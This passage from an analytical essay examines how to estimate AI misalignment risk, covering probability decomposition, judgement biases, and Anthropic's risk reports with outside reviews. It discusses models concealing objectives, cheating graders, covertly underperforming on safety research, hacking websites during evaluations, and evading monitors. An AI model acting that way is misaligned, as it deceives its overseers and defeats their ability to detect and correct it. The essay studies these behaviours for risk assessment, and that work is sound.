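| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the forecasters' own totals | 0.3% | 1% |

The group ended up more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. In May, its overall estimate was about five times the product of its answers on the individual premises, as critics of long chains would predict, but in September the product was three times the overall estimate.

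Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a figure higher or lower than the median of the forecasters' own totals. Suppose three people judge a risk with two steps. The first says 50% and 50%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%, but the three totals are 25%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. If the second person instead says 90% and 40%, and the third 40% and 90%, the medians still multiply to 25%, but the median total is 36%. These differences arise without anyone making a mistake, so the fivefold gap in May is only weak evidence that breaking the risk into steps lowered anyone's estimate.

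Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a figure significantly different from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Their September numbers partly answer this. Seventeen of the 21 gave one figure for each premise and a clear total. Thirteen of these totals were close to the product, allowing for rounding, while three were higher and one was lower (12%, against a product of 16%). Among the nine earlier reviewers who gave all six figures, only Kokotajlo's total was far from his product. Most of these people presumably got their totals by multiplying, so the agreement doesn't show what they would have estimated without seeing the steps.

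The two largest gaps between the product and the overall estimate may come from forecasters misreading the questions. One superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, although the six answers multiply to 0.007%. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for those premises and 15% overall, although the product is 0.4%. These answers make more sense as unconditional probabilities. Someone who sees about a 5% chance of catastrophe might answer close to 5% at each late step if they forget to assume that the earlier steps had happened. This is the crudest form of the critics' first error, and it makes the product far too low.

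The superforecasters' 1% estimate and their higher answer to another question could both be reasonable, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show a downward bias. For the other question, they supposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would exist by 2070. They then gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. But they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 40%, so the joint probability is about 2.4%. It also covers 130 more years than the 1% does.

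Superforecasters have also given very low figures without breaking the risk into steps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 1%, because the group consisted of sceptics. The concerned experts in the same project said 20%, about 170 times as much. That gap is far larger than a fivefold bias from the method, so assessors should be more concerned about whom they ask.

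### Detailed stories seem too probable

"A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer.

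Another of the experiments asked professionals for numbers, so its result is harder to explain by supposing that they took "likely" to mean something like "in character", as the students may have. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave 115 analysts one of two versions of several questions. Some analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first version and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe even though it required an extra event.

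A scenario about hidden goals can have the same effect. "The system acquires a hidden goal in training, behaves well until release, and then causes serious harm that monitoring misses" is a better story than the vague-sounding "The system causes serious harm", but it is less probable. A person who judges the detailed scenario as a whole is likely to overestimate its probability.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) found a similar error with bets on drawing marbles. In one bet, a player won by drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. In another, the player had to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The second bet wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷), slightly less often than the first, but most people preferred it. They seem to have started from the 90% and adjusted too little for the seven draws.

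These results complicate the case against breaking a risk into steps. Suppose someone gives a complicated scenario a 5% probability when asked directly and 1.6% when working through its steps. The direct estimate may have been too high, although critics of the method take the gap as a sign that the steps lowered the estimate too far. Only an outcome or a much better-informed estimate can show which figure was further off.

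Tversky and Kahneman also found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, about 25% made this mistake. Counting cases seems to make it easier to see that the second group is part of the first. Assessors could do the same for hidden goals by asking how many of a thousand similar systems would have them, and in how many of those monitoring would fail.

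### Missing branches and longer lists

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to divide 100 starting failures among the branches.

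People who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures under "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees from which the experimenters had removed three branches. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved those failures to the last branch:

| Tree | "All other problems" should get | People gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | | 7.8 |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8 | 14.0 |
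| Without battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 61.1 | 22.7 |

Participants in the last group worked from a tree that didn't mention the battery, and they still put fewer than a quarter of failures outside the named branches. Experienced mechanics also put far too few there. So if an assessor forgets an important route to hidden goals, the "other" category will be too small to make up for it, and adding up the routes will give too low an estimate for H.

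The experimenters also found that a branch looked more important when they split it in two. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built this effect into a general account of probability judgement in *Support Theory*. They proposed that when people compare two rival hypotheses, A and B, their judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A), the support for A, is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. Support belongs to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts. If we split A into two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that

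s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes familiar ones more vivid. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probabilities of various causes of death. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category put it at 58%, while those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, which brought the sum of all the separate estimates to 126%.

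Support theory could explain why a chain might lower an estimate. Carlsmith's six premises can also be read as a list of six ways to avoid catastrophe. If naming causes of death makes them seem more probable, naming ways to avoid catastrophe should make avoiding it seem more probable. Soares's survival chain instead lists several ways to fail, and the risk comes out high. Tversky and Koehler did not test chains of premises, so this extends their theory, but it would explain both complaints without assuming that either side reasons worse.

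The effects in the death experiment were modest. Splitting the category multiplied the estimate by about 1.3 for natural causes and 1.7 for unnatural ones. If listing routes to hidden goals had the same effect, it would raise a 2% estimate to between 2.5% and 3.3%. The effect could be larger for AI, since people know much less about how AI systems acquire goals than about causes of death.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

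The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, seems to show the conjunction fallacy in AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. The group contacted people who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences. One question asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

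The second question is narrower. It covers only extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while the first also covers other ways AI advances could cause extinction, such as someone using AI as a weapon. Yet the median answer was 5% to the broad question (149 people) and 10% to the narrow one (162 people).

Katja Grace, who led the survey, called the second figure "weirdly more" than the first in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* She suggested that the difference might be an accident, since different people answered the two questions and the median lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so if 49% of one group and 51% of another say 10% or more, the medians can be 5% and 10% even though the groups hardly differ.

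The same difference appeared in the next round a year later, reported in Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians were again 5% for the broad question (1,321 researchers) and 10% for the narrow one (661 researchers). Chance is a less convincing explanation with samples this large. The round numbers still exaggerate the gap, because the means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference of about a fifth. A third group answered the broad question with "within the next 100 years" added, and its median was also 5%.

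One explanation is that "inability to control" supplies a cause, like the invasion of Poland, and so makes extinction easier to imagine. Another is that respondents may have taken the inability for granted and estimated the chance of extinction given that inability. For example, someone might see a 50% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance of extinction if they can't. On this reading, that person would answer 10% to the narrow question. If they think AI could cause extinction in no other way, they should answer 5% to the broad one. These figures are invented, but they reproduce both medians without any conjunction fallacy. The survey results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because respondents weren't asked how they had understood the question.

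AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions another round in 2024, whose results are still to come. Papers from 2026 still use the 2023 figures as their benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% beforehand to a version of the broad question. This provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and the organisers had also changed the response format.

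*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers asked 241 language models the broad question, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Anyone who shares that view should give a narrow probability close to the broad one, but no higher. Language models would be convenient subjects for a better test, because an experimenter can give the same model each wording in a fresh conversation, though the results might not apply to people.

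The answer scale can affect an estimate far more than one extra clause. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, in the tournament the post describes, the general public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when given as odds instead of percentages. A percentage scale seems to pull answers towards numbers between 1 and 99. The reader wondered whether the same would happen to experts and superforecasters. If it does, direct estimates of small risks will often be too high. A chain of steps is less prone to this error, because several ordinary percentages can multiply to a figure so small that few people would give it directly.

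### Does breaking a question up make it more accurate?

All these experiments show that formats change answers. Whether breaking a question into parts makes the answer more accurate is a separate issue, which researchers have tested mostly on quantities they could look up.

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong gave ten estimation problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Some people estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several components and multiplied them. The second method improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates worse on other problems. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that people should use it selectively.

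Multiplying helps people estimate an unfamiliar quantity because they know more about its parts. Someone with no idea how many nappies a country uses in a year may have a fair idea how many babies it has and how often a parent changes a nappy. Assessors are unsure of H too, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the steps that lead to it. The improvement also concerns quantities rather than chains of conditional probabilities, which add the danger of conditioning too little.

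Tests on probabilities are less encouraging. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions over uncertain quantities, either directly or by estimating components. Using components did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often people are right.

More recent work has tried using the steps to find better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to build "conditional trees", diagrams of earlier events that would raise or lower the probability of a later one. Eight forecasters then judged how informative the answer to each question would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By their judgments, questions from the trees that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two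 forecasting sites. This measures how much the forecasters expected to learn, and nobody can yet check whether their estimates of extinction became more accurate. The result does suggest that writing down a chain of steps can help people decide what to watch, even if the product of its probabilities is unreliable.

### The push from each format

No experiment has compared all these formats on a premise like H, but the results support some rough expectations:

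| How the assessor gets the estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Judges one vivid, detailed story as a whole | Too high |
| Multiplies many steps that are each likely | Too low, if the assessor conditions too little or avoids high figures |
| Multiplies many steps that are each unlikely | Too high, if the assessor avoids low figures |
| Adds up a long list of separate routes | Too high |
| Uses a short list with a category for "other" | Too low, because "other" gets too little |
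| Picks a percentage for a very rare event | Too high |

It is therefore reasonable to worry that a long chain of likely steps makes an estimate too low, but the data don't support a general correction. An assessor who multiplied the superforecasters' 0.2% by five to remove the bias would also have had to divide their September product by three.

A developer can measure the effect on its own assessors instead. It could randomly assign them either to estimate H directly or to work through the steps, then compare the two groups' estimates before anyone discusses them. Random assignment matters because people who already think the risk is low may prefer chains, while people who think it is high may prefer lists of routes. With only a few assessors in each group, differences between people would hide all but a very large effect, so the developer would need to pool results from many assessments.

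## Whether the premise and the mechanism can be judged independently

Multiplying the premise by the mechanism requires separate estimates of H and of F given H, and so does grading them separately. H and F don't have to be independent for the multiplication to be valid, but the assessor must correctly picture the cases in which H is true. That is hard when the evidence against H comes from the same monitoring that fails if F is true. Anthropic has run into this problem in its risk reports since October 2025, and the August 2026 report sets out the two parts most explicitly.

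### Three factors in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* covers events up to 15 July. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations, after subtracting what people prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for its models. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

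Anthropic then divides misalignment into kinds. It is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it arises only in conditions narrow enough for tests to have missed. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

expected unmitigated harm = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × share of harm unmitigated

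| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Will safeguards mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The last row is close to the running example. The probability of occurrence corresponds to H, and the unmitigated share corresponds roughly to F given H.

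The last factor is the unmitigated share of harm, not of incidents. Suppose ten incidents would do $100 million of damage in total, with nine doing $1 million each and the tenth doing $91 million. Monitoring that stops only the nine small ones catches 90% of the incidents but leaves 91% of the harm. An assessor who estimated the unmitigated share from a monitor's catch rate could therefore be badly wrong.

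Mowshowitz calls the factoring an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic describes them in words rather than numbers. If "very unlikely" can mean 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" mitigation can leave a quarter to a half of the harm, then the premise is uncertain by a factor of 50 and the mechanism by a factor of two.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in its previous reports to "low" without revising its argument to match. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's reason, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", and its view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The incidents are evidence of a kind, since they bear on how far anyone should trust arguments like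 this one, although The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk could not have been rated "very low", because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to say "medium", though he adds that nobody seems to have strictly defined the difference between these ratings.

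### From the pilot to August

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, was practice for duties that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered only sabotage and left out lesser faults such as flattering users (Anthropic, 2025). It relied mainly on evidence from one closely studied model, Claude Opus 4, and stated the conditions under which the analysis would cover later models.

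Samuel Bowman, the pilot's first author, described the ideal form of such an argument in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The developer would argue separately that the model will probably never try to commit catastrophic sabotage, and that even if it did try, people would notice and intervene before anything too bad happened. If each argument were good enough alone, a mistake in one would not matter much.

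Bowman said that developers can no longer rely on models being incapable of simple sabotage, because current models can do a decent amount of harm when nobody monitors them or tries to stop them. He thought the argument about misalignment almost worked. A developer in this position needs both the premise to be unlikely and the safeguards to do some good. METR combined motive, means and opportunity in its Frontier Risk Report for much the same reason.

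In February 2026 Anthropic made the exercise a regular requirement. Its policy required a fuller case about misalignment once a model could do a certain amount of AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold had come to depend on judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it had promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Later that month it rewrote the policy to require risk reports covering all its deployed models.

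Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 starts with three claims about the model:

- Prior expectations: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose all make dangerous goals unlikely.
- Alignment assessment: tests before release found no dangerous coherent goals.
- Inability to undermine the assessment: the model could not have distorted those tests enough to hide such goals.

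Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, opens its sabotage section with the same claims. The claim about undermining the assessment concerns the strength of oversight, which is part of the mechanism in the running example. But Anthropic needs this claim to support the premise, because a clean test result is weak evidence if a misaligned model could also have produced it.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, Anthropic argued that if the model were coherently misaligned, the assessment would probably have detected it. Anthropic still rated the risk very low when it introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it saw new ways that Fable 5's general release could lead to harm.

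By August, Anthropic had put the claim about oversight first. Claim 1 is now that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and lists that possibility among its concerns.

METR has reviewed several of these arguments as an outside party. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) read an unredacted version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public text closer to the revision. METR also drew on its own tests of the model on software tasks, which had given it an impression of how readily recent models cheat. These tests provide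 useful evidence about the premise because they don't rely on the developer's monitoring.

METR was harsher about another part of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a criticism of the argument, so the conclusion could still be true, but readers would need another reason to believe it.

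Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

### Evidence from a quiet monitor

If a monitor finds nothing over some period, hidden goals become less probable, but how much less depends on how likely the monitor was to catch them, and the mechanism concerns that same likelihood.

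Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability for H, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. Out of a thousand similar systems, 100 have hidden goals. A monitor that would catch 90% of cases flags 90 of these and leaves 10 among the 910 systems that stay quiet. A quiet system then has a 10 in 910 chance of having hidden goals, or 1.1%. A monitor that would catch only 20% flags 20 and leaves 80 among 980 quiet systems, or 8.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers:

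P(H | no alarm) = P(H) × P(no alarm | H) / [P(H) × P(no alarm | H) + P(not H)]

90% monitor: 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%
20% monitor: 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%

An assessor who changes one figure must therefore change the other. Suppose an assessor trusts the 90% monitor and expects it to do as well next year, regardless of what it missed this year. They report 1.1% for H and 10% for F given H, which multiply to 0.11%. Then a new test shows that the monitor catches only 20% of cases. If the assessor raises only F given H, to 80%, the product becomes 0.9%. If they also correct H to 8.2%, it becomes 6.5%, about sixty times the original figure. Putting the premise and mechanism in separate paragraphs makes it easy to update one figure and not the other, especially if different people are responsible for them.

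In the running example, monitoring has an 80% chance of failing, so the monitor catches 20% of cases. If the probability of H is 2% after a quiet period with this monitor, it was about 2.5% before. Anyone who reports both the 2% and the 80% therefore needs evidence for the 2% that comes almost entirely from sources other than the monitor.

A weak monitor is more useful if it gets many chances. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to attempt something harmful many times, or at least reason about it a lot, and that monitoring would catch at least one instance. If each of ten attempts has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which is close to the 90% monitor's chance of catching a single attempt.

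That arithmetic depends on the misses being independent. Anthropic's monitoring includes a second filter that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of its tests the filter also discarded most of the true alarms. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are more or less random, and a real problem if they follow a pattern. If a monitor cannot detect a whole class of behaviour, ten instances are no easier to catch than one, and a long period without alarms is little better evidence that the behaviour is absent than a short one.

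Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious trouble promptly. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began because of the incidents at OpenAI. Evaluations differ from everyday use, so we can't infer the monitor's catch rate from this, but it does make a figure like 90% seem optimistic.

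Some evidence about H doesn't depend on the monitor. An assessor can study what the training rewards, look inside the model with interpretability tools, or use tests that outsiders built for other purposes. Anthropic also lists "experience with prior models" among its reasons, but this evidence is only partly independent, because much of it came from similar tests and monitoring. If those methods have a blind spot, every earlier model may have had a clean record because of it.

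Redwood Research thinks current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors", meaning before anyone looks at the assessment. If much of this reassurance comes from the models' limited abilities, it will weaken as they improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was less confident than before in an assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

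### Supposing that the premise is true

Under the Ramsey test, an assessor supposes H while changing their other beliefs as little as possible, but when H is very unlikely, even the smallest change that keeps those beliefs consistent may be large. For example, an engineer who supposes that a bridge with a perfect inspection record is about to collapse should also suppose that something was wrong with the inspections.

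Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, people have failed to detect it and are therefore unlikely to mitigate it. He thinks Anthropic gives too little weight to "how wrong their world model has to be" in that case. Anthropic's definition strengthens his point, because it counts misalignment as pervasive only if training or testing ought to reveal it. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, training and testing have already failed to reveal it.

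Suppose the assessor thinks the monitor is equally likely to catch 90% or 20% of hidden goals, so that on average it misses 45%. Suppose also that 100 out of a thousand systems have hidden goals. Fifty of these are checked by the 90% monitor, which misses five, and fifty by the 20% monitor, which misses forty. So if a system has hidden goals and its monitor didn't flag it, there is an 89% chance (40 out of 45) that the monitor is the 20% one. The chance that monitoring will miss the hidden goals again therefore rises from 45% to 72%.

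The quiet period has also lowered H from 10% to 4.8%. Multiplying this by the old 45% gives 2.1%, but the correct product is 3.4%, because the quiet period has made a bad outcome more likely if the premise is true. A report that counted only the fall in H would understate the risk.

The objection can go too far. Misalignment can escape detection because it hasn't yet led to any harmful act, and monitoring may still catch the first one. Tests before release are meant to detect a disposition, while monitoring in use is meant to detect actions, so monitoring can work even where the tests failed. It may well work if the tests missed the misalignment because they were unrealistic, but if they missed it because the model has strong covert capabilities, both have probably failed. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" is therefore defensible only if unrealistic tests are a reasonably probable explanation,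 and Mowshowitz grants that the phrase isn't a strong claim.

Mowshowitz also accepts, within Anthropic's framework, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. He writes that people are "pretty blind" but would probably know about it. Someone who agrees with Anthropic about the premise and with Mowshowitz about the mechanism might raise the unmitigated share from 40% to 90%, which multiplies that part of the risk by 2.25. An error about the premise could change the risk by much more than that.

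Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to the tests behind the premise. Anthropic thinks that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz answers that it undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters here. In Bayes' rule, P(no alarm | H) should be the probability that the tests miss a model with hidden goals, which can't be estimated from their results on well-behaved models.

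Assessors could guard against this by changing what they ask their experts. An expert asked "How good is our monitoring?" may answer for the world as they believe it to be. It would be better to ask, "Suppose we learn tomorrow that this system has had hidden goals for the past year. How likely is it that our monitoring will still catch it before serious harm?" The expert then has to explain why monitoring missed those goals for a year before giving a number.

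### Goals planted on purpose

Most evidence about the mechanism comes from tests on goals that researchers planted in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known of these tests, an alignment audit.

Researchers trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents. In effect, it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model, whether or not the result was good for the user. After further training, it would not admit to this objective.

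Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

This is good evidence that people with full access can uncover a concealed objective when they know to look for one. It is weaker evidence of how often they would succeed. If teams with full access succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed in about one trial out of twenty. F is also about routine monitoring of a system in use, which rarely involves three days of undivided attention from a team of specialists. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas people in an ordinary audit who have found nothing by the second day may reasonably conclude that there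 is nothing to find.

Planted goals may also differ from natural ones. Marks and colleagues' model had read documents that described the flaws it was exploiting, so a team with the training data could search for them. If a goal emerged gradually from many training tasks, there might be no such documents to find. But the researchers had also trained their model to conceal its objective. A model with a natural goal might not have had that training, which could make the goal easier to find. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so these experiments support a wide range for F given H rather than a single figure like 80%.

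Anthropic also uses such models to argue that dangerous goals are unlikely. One of its reasons in February was that researchers find it hard to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models even when they try. This is fair evidence about the premise, but it weakens the evidence about the mechanism. If the research models are mostly crude, catching them shows little about whether a subtly misaligned model would be caught, and the premise in the example is about a system that looks well behaved.

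A more natural method is to reward a model for the wrong thing and see what else it learns. Mowshowitz recounts that, for the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating. The model then cheated in situations unlike those it had trained on, if they involved some kind of score or grader. Elsewhere it still looked fairly well aligned. The researchers hadn't directly trained the wider habit, so it is closer to a natural case than a goal planted through documents is. But they still chose what to reward, and they knew what to look for.

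### Underperformance that nobody planted

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, although its developers had not set up this behavior. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

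This imaginary result would meet part of the premise, since the developer didn't intend the behaviour and the model didn't disclose it. But H describes a system working towards some end, and this model might only be reluctant to do certain tasks, just as a person who quietly does poor work on an assignment they dislike may have no larger plan.

The monitors' failure to raise an alert would also be evidence about detection, and it wouldn't depend on a planted goal. A single case of a mild fault couldn't establish the 80% figure in the running example, but it would support Mowshowitz's doubt.

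In Anthropic's scheme, a discovery like this would move a form of misalignment from "unknown" to "known". Its probability of occurrence would rise to nearly 100%, leaving the questions of how much harm it could do and how much of that harm people can prevent. An assessor using the running example should then split the premise into an observation, "this model sometimes underperforms without disclosing it", and a guess, "this model pursues a lasting hidden goal". Treating the guess as established would be as wrong as ignoring the finding.

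Matched tasks also offer a way around the circularity in the evidence about H. They compare the model's results on similar work described in two different ways, which can reveal a gap even if no monitor flags anything. This comparison can also miss things, but not necessarily the same things as a monitor that reads the model's outputs and reasoning.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An assessor who has handled all of this well may still have made a mistake somewhere. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for that. They were interested in arguments that some catastrophe, such as a disaster at a particle accelerator, is extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

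P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone has miscalculated. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added so much that the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

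The correction matters most when the argument gives a very small number. Suppose an argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. If the argument gives a risk of 1.6%, the total is 1.9%, which is only slightly higher. If it gives 0.01%, the total is 0.51%, about fifty times the argument's figure. Refining the argument so that it gives 0.001% instead of 0.01% barely changes the total.

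P(X|not A) is usually the hardest part to estimate. It should be the probability the assessor would give X without the argument, not 100%, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. When METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, it was in effect giving a low P(A), so the risk has to be judged on other grounds. A weak argument can also be evidence in itself. Mowshowitz became modestly less confident that the risk was low after reading the August report, because he had expected the arguments to be stronger.

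Anthropic seems to have applied the formula informally when it raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low". The incidents lowered its confidence in the argument, so it raised the overall estimate without changing its parts. The change would have been easier to check if Anthropic had named the claims it had come to doubt and said what the risk would be if they were false.

The claim about covert capabilities would be the place to start, since both the premise and the mechanism depend on it. Return to the assessor who began with 10% for H and trusted the 90% monitor. If the models lack strong covert capabilities, the chance that the system has hidden goals and monitoring misses them again is 0.11%. If the models have them, the quiet period was no evidence at all. H goes back to 10%, monitoring fails almost every time, and the chance is close to 10%. For someone who is 90% sure that the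 models lack such capabilities, the total is

0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.1%

About nine-tenths of this total comes from the case in which the argument fails. Even a perfect monitor for models without covert capabilities would reduce the total only to 1%. If better evidence raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95% that the models lack those capabilities, the total would fall to 0.6%.

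## Whether readers take conditionals for forecasts

An assessor can estimate the premise and the mechanism carefully and still mislead readers who forget that the claim is conditional. Nordmann assumes that people do this when he complains about foreshortening, but he supported the assumption with passages from ethicists rather than measurements. Psychologists have measured several related mistakes, mostly with cards, bets and elections. In some public cases, a qualification in a technical document was missing from the headlines about it.

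### "If" understood as "and"

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how common each combination of p and q was, then asked them how probable "if p then q" was. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, describe one of the packs of cards in these experiments. It held 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. Participants judged the sentence "If the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it." The answer depends on what they took "if" to mean, and the same three readings are possible for the running example:

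| Reading of "if p then q" | Card sentence | Hidden-goals sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Not p, or q" | 89% | 99.6% |
| q, supposing p | 20% | 80% |
| "p and q" | 2.7% | 1.6% |

The results ruled out the textbook reading of "if p, then q" as "not p, or q". Half of the participants gave the probability of q supposing p, and most of the others gave the probability of "p and q".

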